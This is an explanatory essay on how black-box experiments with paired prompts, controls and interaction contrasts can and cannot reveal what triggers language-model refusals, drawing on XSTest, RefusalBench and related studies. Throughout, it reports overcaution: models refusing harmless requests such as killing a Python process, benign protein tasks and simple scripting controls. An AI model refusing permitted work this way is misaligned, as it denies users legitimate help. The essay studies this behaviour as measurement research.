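# What black-box tests can and cannot show about why a language model refuses

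## What does it mean to ask why a model refused?

Language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Llama answer most requests and decline the rest. A refusal is any response that declines a request, whether it came from the model or from a filter around the model. Developers train models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, and many add separate classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. A guardrail is any mechanism that can block or decline a request, including the model's own training. Guardrails also stop some harmless requests, and users can rarely tell what triggered them.

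Suppose a programmer asks a model, "How do I kill a Python process?" Killing a process means stopping a running program, so the question is routine and the model answers it. Later the programmer complains to the model about a colleague and then asks the same question in the same conversation. This time the model refuses. The word "kill" appeared both times, so it doesn't explain the difference by itself. The complaint alone may have caused the refusal, in which case the model might have refused any question that came after it. Or the combination of the word and the complaint may have caused it. The refusal could also be due to chance, since a model can respond differently to the same input on different runs.

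Asking a model why it refused does not establish the reason, so the reason has to be found through tests. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that the justifications language models give for their decisions tend not to match the reasoning that produced them.

### The refusal rule

Two terms divide up everything the system receives. Content, written x, is what the request asks for and the words in which it asks. Context, written c, is all the rest: the system prompt (standing instructions that an operator places before the conversation), earlier turns, a persona, a stated purpose, a required answer format. The refusal rule is then the function

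R(x, c) = the probability that the system refuses content x in context c.

In the example x is the Python question, and c is first an empty conversation and then a conversation containing the complaint.

R has to be a probability because many refusals are not repeatable. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent several thousand test prompts to six current models, then sent each refused prompt, except those in the harmful set, to the same model four more times. Between 2 and 15 percent of these repeated prompts, depending on the model, got a mixture of refusals and answers. Jordan treats the figures as orders of magnitude because they depend on how one counts borderline replies. Still, they suggest that R is near 0 or 1 for most prompts and in between for a minority large enough to matter.

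A trigger is a feature of the input that raises R. We classify triggers by comparing R within a fixed set of contents X and a fixed set of contexts C.

- The rule is content-driven if R changes with x but never with c, so that R(x, c) = R(x, c′) for every x in X and every pair of contexts in C.
- It is context-driven if R changes with c but never with x, so that R(x, c) = R(x′, c) throughout.
- It contains an interaction if the effect of changing the content depends on the context: for some choice of values, R(x, c) − R(x′, c) differs from R(x, c′) − R(x′, c′).

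Content and context can also both matter without interacting, when each adds its own fixed amount to the probability.

Let x′ be the same question with "stop" in place of "kill". Suppose the system refuses both versions 1 percent of the time in an empty conversation, but after the complaint it refuses "kill" 60 percent of the time and "stop" 1 percent. Changing the word then makes no difference in the empty conversation and a 59-point difference after the complaint, which is an interaction. If the system also refused "stop" 60 percent of the time after the complaint, the rule would be context-driven on these four prompts. If it instead refused "kill" 60 percent of the time and "stop" 1 percent in both conversations, the rule would be content-driven.

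Context can affect a test without the tester noticing. In *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models*, Gupta first found a run of refusals on ambiguous prompts in Claude Haiku 4.5 but not in three other models. Gupta then repeated the study with a separate session for each prompt and found that the pattern was an artifact of sending the prompts one after another in a single conversation. The earlier prompts had acted as context for the later ones, as the complaint about the colleague did for the request that followed it.

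### Minimal pairs and XSTest

A minimal pair is two prompts meant to differ in only one respect. Replacing "kill" with "stop" gives a minimal pair in content, and the Python question with and without the complaint is a minimal pair in context. A perturbation is a deliberate change to a prompt, such as deleting, masking or replacing a part, that turns one member of the pair into the other. The two prompts may still differ in other respects, because swapping a single word can also change how natural or common a sentence is, and a model may respond to that.

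Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) began the systematic testing of refusals with paired prompts in *XSTest*. They wrote 250 safe questions by hand, 25 for each of ten types, using vocabulary that also appears in unsafe requests. Some questions contain words with two meanings or figures of speech, while others ask about violence in a video game or a historical atrocity. The team then changed the wording as little as possible to create 200 unsafe contrasts, for example by replacing "a Python process" with "a person" in "How can I kill a Python process?"

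Llama 2, a model that Meta released in 2023, did worst. With its original system prompt, it fully refused 38 percent of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6 percent, for example by calling it unsafe to kill time at an airport and then suggesting ways to pass the time. Removing the system prompt lowered full refusals by 24 points, to 14 percent. On the unsafe contrasts, it lowered refusals by only 2 points, from 99.5 to 97.5 percent. The effect of the context therefore depended on the content, which is an interaction by the definition above, though the system prompt could have raised the 97.5 percent rate by at most 2.5 points. A claim about R also needs a stated set of prompts, because a tester who had used only the unsafe questions would have concluded that the system prompt hardly mattered.

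XSTest is now saturated, meaning current models score too well for the test to distinguish between them. The Future of Life Institute (2025) listed scores between 0.95 and 0.99, out of 1, for models from six developers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, which draws on results for 81 models, marks the test as saturated. In August 2026, the six models in Jordan's screen wrote refusals to between 0.4 and 2.8 percent of the safe questions.

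The same six models still refused between 15.2 and 45.2 percent of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer collection of harmless requests that look alarming. Röttger and colleagues had warned that their test has only negative predictive power, meaning that failing it demonstrates a weakness but a model that passes may still have one. The test also uses short English questions in single-turn conversations, so it barely examines the effect of context other than the system prompt.

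Newer measurements have not fully closed that gap. The safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) scores models on harmful and harmless requests of the same harm type. Some of its prompts come from OR-Bench, a much larger collection of harmless requests that seem toxic. Artificial Analysis deliberately left areas where context matters a lot, such as data privacy, for a future release.

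### Three questions in one

"Why did the model refuse?" can mean at least three things: which inputs the system refuses, which features of an input determine whether the system refuses it, and what computation, inside the model or around it, produces the decision.

A refusal rate is evidence about which inputs a model refuses, but only for the prompts tested. To find which features of a prompt affect refusal, the tester has to change them, for example by replacing a word or removing a complaint, and see whether the refusal rate changes. Neither result shows what computation the model performs, because very different programs can produce the same refusals.

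Röttger and colleagues inferred from outputs alone that models often rely on simple rules of the form "killing" → refusal, which they call lexical overfitting. This is a plausible summary of the behaviour, but as an account of the computation it goes further than the data, and their own results fit it imperfectly. Llama 2 with its system prompt fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in safe contexts such as video games, but only 3 of the 25 figures of speech (in another 17 cases it mixed refusal with an answer). Both groups are full of alarming words, which suggests that something besides vocabulary affected the refusals, although the comparison is loose because the words differ. Röttger and colleagues leave the internal mechanisms to future research.

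Perturbing a prompt can narrow down which of its features triggered a refusal. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) masked individual words in prompts and measured how the output of a small Llama model changed. The words this method picked out matched human annotations of the likely trigger with an accuracy of 0.71. A more elaborate method, which assigns each word a share of the credit for the result, reached 0.82. These scores only measure agreement with the annotators, so a method could score well by picking the same wrong words they did.

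To study the computation, researchers look at activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer and each token position (a token is a word or a piece of one). *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) starts from harmful training examples, removes the openly harmful words, and treats the remaining wording as candidate triggers. The activations for harmless requests that the model refused were closer to those for the candidate triggers than were the activations for harmless requests that it accepted. This evidence comes from inside the model, but it is still a correlation. To show that an internal pattern causes refusals, researchers have to change the pattern and check whether refusals change, as they do in the work on refusal directions.

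### Who needs which answer

For users, the features usually matter most. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) put sentences such as "I am a defense lawyer" in front of harmless requests to four models small enough for a law office to run on its own machines. Refusals rose significantly in three of the four. When the task was to extract information from real Swiss court judgments, adding a sentence in which the user claimed to work for a supreme court raised the share of paragraphs that Llama 3.1 refused from 19.0 to 40.3 percent. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports that explicit statements of authorization also raised refusal rates for people who defend computer networks. A lawyer who meets such a refusal will probably blame the grim subject matter of the case, even though the model would have answered without the sentence about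 the lawyer's job.

Developers want to fix the fault. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have run XSTest on their models, according to Bocconi University, where some of XSTest's creators worked. Developers can train a model on the prompts it wrongly refused, but Casper and colleagues caution that this can leave the underlying problem in place. If the complaint triggered the refusal, training the model on a hundred harmless uses of "kill" may do little.

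Auditors, the outside examiners who assess a system for regulators or the public, may face the most demanding version of the question. In some jurisdictions, people harmed by an automated decision may have a right to an explanation. The US standards institute NIST, whose guidance Casper and colleagues quote, says an explanation should correctly reflect the reason for the output or the system's process. Taken literally, this requires describing the system's computation, which auditors have mostly been unable to see.

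### What a tester can see, and what more testing can settle

Black-box access lets a tester send inputs and see outputs, but not what happens in between. White-box access lets a tester read or change the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its activations. Some forms of access fall between the two, such as seeing the probabilities the model assigns to its next words. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it gives them concrete evidence about the specific system they are auditing. A tester with this access can estimate R for any prompt the system accepts but, as Casper and colleagues note, cannot study an input or output filter separately from the rest of the system.

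More data can fill some gaps in a tester's knowledge. Suppose the tester sends the complaint and the Python question five times, each time in a fresh conversation, and gets five answers. The system could still refuse often, since one that refuses 45 percent of the time would answer all five about one time in twenty. After 300 answers and no refusals, the same one-in-twenty standard puts the upper limit on the refusal rate near 1 percent.

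Other gaps remain however much one tests. Suppose that in one system, the model has learned in training to decline when "kill" follows an angry message, while in another, a separate filter catches the same combination and returns the same apology equally fast. R(x, c) is identical in the two systems for every x and c, so no number of queries can tell them apart. A fact about a system is identifiable if, under stated assumptions, enough evidence of the available kind would determine it. With black-box access, a tester can identify R(x, c) for any prompt they can repeat, provided the system stays the same and each run is independent, but they cannot identify which of the two mechanisms is at work.

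Casper and colleagues observe that, without assumptions, a finite number of queries guarantees nothing about a black-box system, since the next prompt could always be an exception. A tester therefore has to assume something, such as that the rule treats similar complaints alike.

The choice of queries also affects what a test can show. If a tester always sends the complaint and the word "kill" together, they can't tell which one caused the refusal, however many times they repeat the test. Sending the question without the complaint, and the complaint with a different question, is enough to find out without examining the model's internals.

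## When can paired prompts separate content, context and their interaction?

Suppose for now that the system either always refuses a given prompt or always answers it. The Python example has two yes/no factors: whether the question contains "kill" rather than the milder "stop", and whether the complaint about the colleague comes before it. These give four combinations, or cells. A refusal rule assigns a refusal or an answer to each cell, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible rules.

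A tester now runs one minimal pair after the complaint. The system refuses the question with "kill" and answers the one with "stop", so the word made the difference in that conversation. But the pair covers only two of the four cells. The system could either refuse or answer in each of the two cells without the complaint, so four of the 16 rules fit the result.

| Rule that fits the pair | "kill", no complaint | "stop", no complaint |
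|---|---|---|
| Content alone: refuse "kill" | refuse | answer |
| Content and context together: refuse "kill" only after the complaint | answer | answer |
| Refuse everything except "stop" after the complaint | refuse | refuse |
| Refuse "kill" after the complaint, and "stop" without it | answer | refuse |

Anyone who reports this pair as proof that the model "refuses the word kill" has chosen the top row and ignored the other three.

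The tester can next send "kill" without the complaint. If the system answers, two rules remain possible. One refuses only when both the word and the complaint are present. The other, an odd one, also refuses "stop" in an empty conversation. Only the fourth cell, "stop" with no complaint, can distinguish them. That cell contains neither suspected trigger, so it also serves as the baseline for the other three.

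A tester who skips the prompt with neither factor has to assume how the system would have answered it. The usual assumption is monotonicity, which means that adding a factor never turns a refusal into an answer. Under this assumption, a system that answers "kill" in an empty conversation must also answer "stop" there. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, call monotonicity a strong assumption. Smoking presumably never protects anyone from lung cancer, but alcohol may prevent strokes in some people and cause them in others. Monotonicity could easily fail for refusals too, since a stated profession might make a system more willing to answer one request and less willing to answer another.

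The 16-rule argument comes from epidemiology, where the factors are two exposures and the outcome is a disease. In *On the evolution of concepts*, Pearce and Greenland (2022) credit Greenland and Poole with working through the 16 patterns. According to the study notes *Interaction*, only six of them are free of interaction. For refusals, the six rules are to refuse always, never, only when the content is present, only when the content is absent, only when the context is present, or only when the context is absent. A claim of "no interaction" therefore needs evidence, although the count doesn't show how common each rule is in real systems.

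### The interaction contrast

Real systems refuse with some probability, so each cell holds a rate. Write R₁₁ for the refusal rate with both factors present, R₁₀ with the content only, R₀₁ with the context only, and R₀₀ with neither. The interaction contrast is the difference between two differences:

I = (R₁₁ − R₀₁) − (R₁₀ − R₀₀)

The first bracket is the effect of the content when the context is present, and the second is its effect when the context is absent. Swapping the roles of content and context gives the same number. Here is an example with invented rates.

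| | No complaint | After the complaint | Effect of the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 2% | 10% | 8 points |
| "kill" | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| Effect of "kill" | 18 points | 50 points | **I = 32 points** |

The word raises refusals by 18 points in an empty conversation and by 50 after the complaint, so the contrast is 32 points. This is a clear interaction by the definition that compares differences in R.

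The 16 rules still apply if we treat each run, including its random sampling, as a case that follows one of them. When both factors are present, 60 percent of runs end in refusal. Some of these would also have ended in refusal with "kill" alone, with the complaint alone, or with neither, but they make up at most 20 + 10 + 2 = 32 percent of all runs. In at least 60 − 32 = 28 percent of runs, then, the system refuses only when both factors are present.

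VanderWeele and Knol give this as a general test that does not assume monotonicity. It is stricter than requiring a positive contrast. For instance, rates of 30, 40, 40 and 60 percent give a contrast of 10 points, but the test cannot show that any run needed both factors.

### The same four rates on another scale

The odds of a refusal are the probability of refusing divided by the probability of answering, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Statisticians often model yes/no outcomes in log-odds because the scale has no minimum or maximum. Refusal rates of 2, 10, 20 and 60 percent become −3.89, −2.20, −1.39 and 0.41. On this scale, "kill" adds 2.51 without the complaint and 2.60 after it. The contrast was 32 percentage points when measured in refusal rates, but it is only about 0.1 in log-odds, which is close to zero.

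A system could keep a running score of how suspicious a conversation looks and convert that score into a refusal probability. In one such system, the score starts at −3.89. The word "kill" adds 2.51 and the complaint adds 1.69, whatever else is in the conversation. With both present, the score is 0.31, which gives a refusal rate of 58 percent. A tester would need well over a thousand runs in that condition alone to distinguish this rate from 60 percent.

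So two pieces of evidence that simply add up can look like an interaction. The interaction in R is real, and so are the runs in which the system refuses only when both factors are present: in those, each piece of evidence falls short by itself and the sum is enough. But the four rates give no reason to think that the system has learned anything special about the combination. VanderWeele and Knol make the same point about disease, where even an outcome that requires two exposures need not involve any physical interaction between them. (Some rules remain indistinguishable even with every cell filled, a problem that a later section takes up.)

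The answer changes again if we compare ratios. "Kill" multiplies the refusal rate by ten in an empty conversation but only by six after the complaint, so its effect is weaker on this scale. Real data can show the same pattern. In figures that VanderWeele and Knol quote, the risk of lung cancer was 0.11 percent with neither exposure, 0.67 percent with asbestos only, 0.95 percent with smoking only and 4.5 percent with both. The contrast is positive, at about 3 percentage points, but the joint risk is lower than multiplying the two separate risk ratios would predict. They add that whenever both factors have an effect, there must be an interaction on the difference scale or the ratio scale, or both. Reporting "an interaction" without naming the scale therefore tells readers little more than that both factors matter.

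The right scale depends on the question. *Issues With Interactions* (Rohrer and Arslan, 2021) simulates a company whose mentoring program cuts resignations from 4.5 to 1.1 percent among remote staff and from 46.0 to 32.1 percent among on-site staff. Mentoring has a larger effect on remote staff in log-odds, but it prevents far more resignations per 100 employees on site. A company that wants to keep as many people as possible should compare probabilities.

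The same goes for a developer who wants fewer needless refusals. In the invented example, removing the complaint from 100 conversations would prevent 40 refusals of "kill" and only 8 of "stop". For a claim about how the system weighs evidence, no scale is obviously right, because an outside tester doesn't know how the system gets from evidence to refusal. In the textbook *Causal Inference*, Hernán and Robins (2024) recommend reporting the absolute risk in every group, since a ratio or a difference alone is less informative. For refusals, that means publishing all four rates so readers can calculate whichever contrast they want.

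No change of scale that preserves order can remove an interaction that crosses over. The psychologist Geoff Loftus published this result in 1978, and *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) revisits it. Suppose that the sentence "I am a systems administrator" lowers refusals of "kill" from 40 to 20 percent and raises refusals of "stop" from 1 to 5 percent. The two effects will have opposite directions on every such scale. An interaction of this kind is much better evidence than the 32 points in the table that the system treats the combination differently.

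### Why rates near 0 or 100 percent mislead

An interaction also remains after rescaling if a factor has an effect in one setting and exactly none in another. This seemed to be true in the earlier example, where swapping "stop" for "kill" raised refusals from 1 to 60 percent after the complaint but made no difference in an empty conversation. But a tester can only show that two rates are close, and when both are near zero, that is weak evidence that the factor has no effect. If the true rates in the empty conversation were 1 percent for "kill" and 0.007 percent for "stop", the swap would raise the log-odds of refusal by as much as it does after the complaint. In 300 runs of each, the tester would expect about three refusals for "kill" and none for "stop", which would also be an unsurprising result if the rates were equal.

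The opposite problem occurs when the refusal rate is already near 100 percent. If the system refuses a request 98 percent of the time, adding a complaint that carries the same 1.69 units of evidence as before raises the rate to only 99.6 percent. The complaint seems almost irrelevant, although it moved "stop" from 2 to 10 percent. Even a complaint with several times that weight could add no more than 2 points. Hernán and Robins describe the same limit for ratios: if the risk is already 0.8 without treatment, no treatment can multiply it by more than 1.25.

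*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts about protein design at three levels of biological risk. Anthropic's models refused every prompt at the highest level, so any effect of the type of task could not be seen there. For prompts about harmless human proteins, the same models' refusal rates ranged from 10 to 100 percent depending on the task.

It is therefore better to test requests that the system refuses only some of the time, because content and context can then each raise or lower the refusal rate. These requests are not easy to find, since R is near 0 or 1 for most prompts, as Jordan's repeated tests suggested. If a tester keeps rewording a request until the system refuses it only sometimes, the final wording reflects the quirks of that one model and perhaps some luck. The tester can correct for luck by measuring the chosen prompts again and discarding the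 runs used to select them.

### Why a minimal pair is rarely minimal

All this assumes that the tester changed only the intended factor, which is hard to do in language. "Kill" is the standard technical term for ending a process, so the sentence with "stop" sounds a little less expert. "Kill" also suggests that the process has frozen and won't end normally, which hints at a different purpose. Adding the complaint changes even more. It lengthens the conversation, adds an earlier reply by the model, brings in another person and sets an angry tone. A comparison with an empty conversation changes all of these at once, so the tester can't tell from the interaction contrast which one mattered.

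In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to edit existing test questions slightly so that the correct answer changed. They called each resulting cluster of near-identical examples a contrast set. Models scored up to 25 percent lower on these sets than on the original tests, which suggests that the models had relied on accidental patterns in the original questions.

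Gardner and colleagues wanted to know whether a model's boundary between answers matched the correct one, while someone studying refusal triggers wants to find the model's own boundary, right or wrong. Two of their warnings apply to both aims. Language varies in too many ways for any set of edits to cover everything near an example, so contrast sets, like XSTest, have only negative predictive power. They also advise against watching a model's outputs while writing the edits, because the edits then become tailored to that model's peculiarities.

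Even carefully designed prompts end up differing in more ways than intended. Weidener and colleagues wrote prompts in groups of three that were meant to share a task and differ only in the target protein and its risk level. In the example they print, the human-protein version uses "a protocol" where the toxin version uses "a methodology". The two also name different software tools and binding strengths, and the toxin version includes the label "select agent", the US government's term for regulated pathogens and toxins. The team found no significant difference in prompt length across risk levels and no technical keyword that appeared at only one level. But these checks covered the whole collection, so they don't show that the prompts within each group differ only as intended, and the team concedes that it cannot fully exclude an explanation based on keywords.

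An edit can also overlap with the behaviour the researcher is measuring. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) describes a factorial experiment (one that tests combinations of factors) in which language models took part in classic psychology studies. Some of the models received a one-sentence description of an agreeable personality. The paper acknowledges that the persona wording overlaps with several of the outcomes. If a model is explicitly told to go along with others and then does, the result may show only that it followed an instruction.

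Sometimes a researcher can only describe how two prompts differ, without attributing the result to one of the differences. *AfriSyCo* (2026) examines whether models switch to a wrong answer that the user puts forward. One prompt presents the wrong answer as correct. Another says that an earlier answer suggested it and asks the model to verify it independently. The prompts differ in how firmly they assert the answer and in whether they ask for a check, so the paper treats the result as a contrast between two families of prompts and does not attribute it to assertion alone. A separate 2 × 2 experiment varies two factors in a more controlled way, with 1,415 observations and three wordings fixed in advance.

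### Paraphrases, placebos and controls

Each remedy for these problems rules out a particular alternative explanation, and most experiments need more than one.

Using several paraphrases in each cell reduces the risk that one odd sentence produced the result. Hernán and Robins describe a similar problem in medicine, which they call "versions of treatment": the average effect of a treatment depends on the mix of versions that people received. "A complaint about a colleague" can be weary or menacing, so an average over many versions means little unless the tester says how they chose them. Varying the strength of the context also helps. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), which studies how strongly models expect particular words, suggests using no context, brief context and full context, and crossing these levels with other factors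 in a factorial design. If refusals rise with each step from mild annoyance to fury, anger becomes a more plausible explanation than the presence of another message.

In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used paraphrases on a larger scale to test whether giving a model a persona, such as a particular religion or disability, makes it refuse harmless classification tasks. They combined 15 personas with nine versions of the instructions (three phrasings times three answer formats) across three tasks and 16 models, and also included prompts with no persona. They conclude that researchers have probably overestimated the effect of personas, and warn against crediting a factor with differences that come from the researcher's choice of task, model or wording. But paraphrasing cannot separate the effect of anger from that of length if every version of the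 complaint is both angry and long.

To check whether the suspected trigger caused the change in refusals, the tester needs a placebo edit, which resembles the real edit in size and position but leaves out the trigger. In the Python example, this could be an earlier message of the same length about a colleague's holiday plans. If refusals rise as much after the holiday message as after the complaint, the anger was not responsible. The extra turn, the added length or the mention of a colleague is a more likely cause. For the word "kill", the placebo could change "Python" to "Java". If that also moves the refusal rate, the system is sensitive to small changes in general, and the tester should discount the effect of "kill".

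A negative control is a prompt that the system should answer in every cell. If the complaint also raises refusals of "What is the capital of France?", then its effect is not specific to the Python question. Weidener and colleagues used simple programming tasks with biological data as negative controls and expected almost no refusals. Anthropic's models still refused 27 percent of these prompts at the lowest risk level, and GPT-5.5 refused 97 percent across all levels. In the team's interpretation, such refusals would suggest sensitivity to biology as a topic, so these results weaken any conclusion that the models were reacting specifically to protein design.

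A positive control is a prompt that the system should refuse in every cell. It rules out a missing guardrail or a faulty method of recognizing refusals. Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 prompts that they thought any well-aligned model should refuse at least 95 percent of the time, and ran each five times per model. Three of the 19 models refused only once in 75 runs. When such a model answers both halves of a pair, the tester learns little, since the model answers almost everything on the subject.

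### What precision costs

The margin of error for a contrast comes from adding up the uncertainty of every cell in it. With n independent runs per cell, the usual 95 percent margin is

1.96 × √( Σ R(1 − R) / n )

where the sum runs over the cells that the contrast uses. The term R(1 − R) is largest, at 0.25, when the system refuses half the time. In that worst case, a margin of 10 points either way takes about 190 runs per cell for a simple difference between two prompts, and about 385 per cell for the interaction contrast. Since the interaction also needs four cells where the difference needs two, the totals are roughly 385 and 1,540 runs, or four times as many. Halving the margin to 5 points multiplies all of these figures by four again.

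Most real cases need fewer runs than the worst case. At refusal rates of 2, 10, 20 and 60 percent, about 196 runs per cell would put the contrast of 32 points between roughly 22 and 42. But the log-odds contrast from the same runs would be about 0.1, give or take 1.2. Most of that uncertainty comes from the 2 percent cell, where the tester expects only about four refusals. A tester can therefore be quite sure that there is an interaction in the refusal rates and still have almost no idea whether the evidence simply adds on the log-odds scale or combines in a more complicated way.

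Small interactions are also hard to detect. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, Gelman (2023) compares the interaction with the main effect, which is the average effect of one factor over both levels of the other. In a balanced experiment, the standard error is twice as large for the interaction as for the main effect. If the interaction is also half as large, reaching the same statistical power takes 4² = 16 times as many observations. An experiment with an 80 percent chance of detecting the main effect would have only a 10 percent chance of detecting the interaction, and interaction estimates that reached statistical significance would on average be more than three times too high.

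Gelman stresses that the factor of 16 in sample size depends on the assumed effect sizes. Effects of 25 points in one group and 15 in the other make the interaction half the main effect. With effects of 30 and 10 the factor falls to 4, and with 40 and 0 the interaction is no harder to detect than the main effect. A trigger word that matters only after the complaint is like the 40-and-0 case, and the invented example, with effects of 50 and 18, needs a factor of about 4.5. Testing for an interaction needs the largest samples when the context only slightly strengthens an effect that is already there.

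Experimenters often move from a pair to a 2 × 2 design but keep the same number of runs per cell, which is too few to test the interaction reliably. The research blog Data Colada calculates that if the original comparison had 80 percent power, the interaction test has 51 percent, even when the second factor eliminates the effect completely. If the second factor removes only 70 percent of the effect, the experiment needs four times as many subjects per cell, so a two-cell study with 100 people becomes a four-cell study with 800. The blog also points out that it is a common mistake to claim an interaction because one effect is statistically significant and the other is not. A significant effect of "kill" after the complaint and a non-significant one in an empty conversation may differ by very little, so the tester has to estimate the difference between them.

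### Why more runs do not replace more prompts

These sample sizes refer to independent runs, and 385 runs of a single prompt are independent evidence about that prompt only. They estimate its R very precisely but don't show how the system treats other complaints or other questions containing "kill". If the system always treats a given prompt the same way, the tester learns nothing more after the first run.

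A better plan is to write many sets of four, each built from a different question and a different complaint, and to calculate the contrast within each set. The spread of those contrasts determines the margin of error. If they have a standard deviation of 30 points between sets, the tester needs about 35 sets to get a margin of 10 points for the average, however often each prompt is run. With five sets the margin is at least 26 points, and with one set the tester cannot estimate it.

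The same problem arises when researchers compare groups of models. Weidener and colleagues estimated that the odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. The 95 percent interval ran from 14.6 to 30.3 when they allowed for similarity among responses to the same prompt, and from 5.7 to 77.6 when they allowed instead for similarity among responses from the same model. They call the wider interval the honest one. Their analysis included 12,684 responses but only 18 models.

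Some repetition is still worthwhile. If every prompt in a cell runs once and 60 percent end in refusal, each prompt might have a 60 percent chance of refusal, or the system might always refuse 60 percent of the prompts and always answer the rest. Repeated runs can help distinguish these cases. In the second case, some unmeasured feature of the wording decides the outcome, and the tester should look for it. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues turned off random sampling and used all their runs on different prompts, tens of thousands for each task. Weidener and colleagues ran each of their 141 prompts five times per model, which is too few to measure a single prompt's R precisely but enough to catch many of the prompts that the system sometimes refuses and sometimes answers.

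## What have controlled experiments found about refusal triggers?

Weidener and colleagues applied the paired design of the previous section to biology. They used 47 groups of three prompts, keeping the task the same within each group and changing the protein. The "benign" version names a human protein, and the "borderline" version names one from a dangerous pathogen, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. The "dual-use" version names a toxin or a protein from the most tightly regulated pathogens. In May 2026, the team ran every prompt five times on 19 models, always with the same short system prompt. Anthropic's four models refused 43.8 percent of the benign prompts, 93.1 percent of the borderline ones and all of the dual-use ones. The other models together refused 12.9, 16.5 and 25.2 percent, respectively.

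In Anthropic's models, the protein's effect on refusals depended heavily on the task. The tasks included protocol design (laying out the steps of a procedure) and scripting (writing code to process biological data).

| Task | Human protein | Borderline pathogen | Effect of the pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol design | 25% | 100% | 75 points |
| Scripting | 27% | 35% | 8 points |
| | | | **Interaction: 67 points** |

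This interaction doesn't depend on the choice of scale. Even if the true refusal rate for borderline protocol prompts were only 96 percent, about the lowest value compatible with 100 refusals in 100 runs, the log-odds of refusal would rise by more than 4 for protocol design, compared with 0.4 for scripting. The interaction's exact size is uncertain because the 100 runs in each cell come from only five prompts and four similar models. But Anthropic's models also refused every borderline prompt in the six remaining tasks, so scripting was the only exception among the eight tasks.

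The task and the protein are both part of what the request asks for, so this is an interaction within the content. It rules out the simplest keyword rule, refusing whenever a prompt names a dangerous organism, but not every rule based on wording. In the sample prompts, the toxin version also carries the label "select agent" and differs in several other words, so a filter that reacted to the label alone could produce the same 100 percent at the dual-use level. Wording could explain the difference between protocol design and scripting only if a phrase that triggers refusal appeared with the pathogen in one task but not the other.

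Before running the prompts, Weidener and colleagues also ranked the tasks by how directly someone could use the output to cause harm. Refusal rates for benign prompts roughly followed this ranking, from 10.1 percent for predicting a protein's structure to 100 percent for making a protein more stable. The rank correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88, below the 0.976 that the paper reports. Other providers' models did not follow the same order. Averaged over the three risk levels, Anthropic's models refused 54 percent of scripting prompts and 70 percent of structure prediction prompts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 97 percent and 57 percent.

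### Changing the system prompt

Since the main benchmark used a single system prompt, the team reran 36 prompts on five models with four alternatives: no system prompt, one describing the model as a senior researcher who should use judgment about dual-use risks, one stating that the user was a credentialed biomedical researcher, and one telling the model to refuse when in doubt.

Amazon's Nova Pro refused none of the prompts in the first three conditions and 86.7 percent when told to refuse. Mistral Large 3 went from 0 to 35.6 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed between 94.4 and 100 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 between 80.6 and 87.2 percent. Weidener and colleagues interpret the Claude models' stability as a sign of a filter that screens the biological content before the request reaches the model.

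The stability is partly a ceiling effect. Both Claude models refused every borderline and dual-use prompt in all conditions, so an instruction to refuse couldn't raise the refusal rate on those prompts. Vouching for the user could have lowered it but didn't.

Refusal rates had more room to change on the 12 benign prompts. Sonnet refused these 41.7 percent of the time both with the original system prompt and when told to refuse in case of doubt, and 61.7 percent of the time when the system prompt vouched for the user. The paper states that the confidence intervals for the lower and higher rates do not overlap, but the printed intervals do (30.1 to 54.3 and 49.0 to 72.9), and five runs each of 12 prompts are weaker evidence than 60 independent runs. If the increase is real, it would be less surprising from a classifier that reacts to additional biomedical vocabulary than from a model that follows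 its instructions.

### The provider and the access path

The 21-fold difference in the odds of refusal between Anthropic's models and the rest, mentioned in the previous section, comes partly from the dual-use prompts, all of which Anthropic's models refused. Without those prompts, the ratio falls to 12.9, and the wider of the two 95 percent intervals runs from 3.4 to 48.6. Nobody can assign models to providers at random, so this comparison is observational rather than experimental. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, refused 94.6 percent of all prompts, more than any Claude model, so the difference isn't a simple divide between one cautious company and everyone else.

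The comparison between successive versions of Claude Opus is better controlled, because each version received the same prompts. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 differed in whether they refused in only 6 of 703 matched runs. Opus 4.7 refused in 112 runs where 4.6 had answered, and answered in one where 4.6 had refused. The refusal rate on benign prompts rose from 33.3 to 76.6 percent, and 21 of the 23 newly refused prompts were benign. Something in the system Anthropic serves as Opus 4.7 must have changed, but the outputs don't show whether it was the weights, a filter or a hidden instruction.

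Weidener and colleagues attribute the provider effect to the "access path" (everything between the customer's request and the reply) rather than to the model's weights. Their main evidence is that 2,218 of 2,223 refusals from Anthropic's models received the same reason code, "safety policy". This looks to them like a few standard templates rather than reasoning about individual cases.

That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scoring rules automatically gave this code to any reply the provider had marked as filtered. The provider's marks are better evidence. In the test of system prompts, the vast majority of refusals from Anthropic's models were marked as filtered and had no explanation written by the model. The near-perfect agreement between Opus 4.5 and 4.6 also fits this account, since two models with different training would be unlikely to match so closely on their own.

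### Personas, and what a ranking of factors can hide

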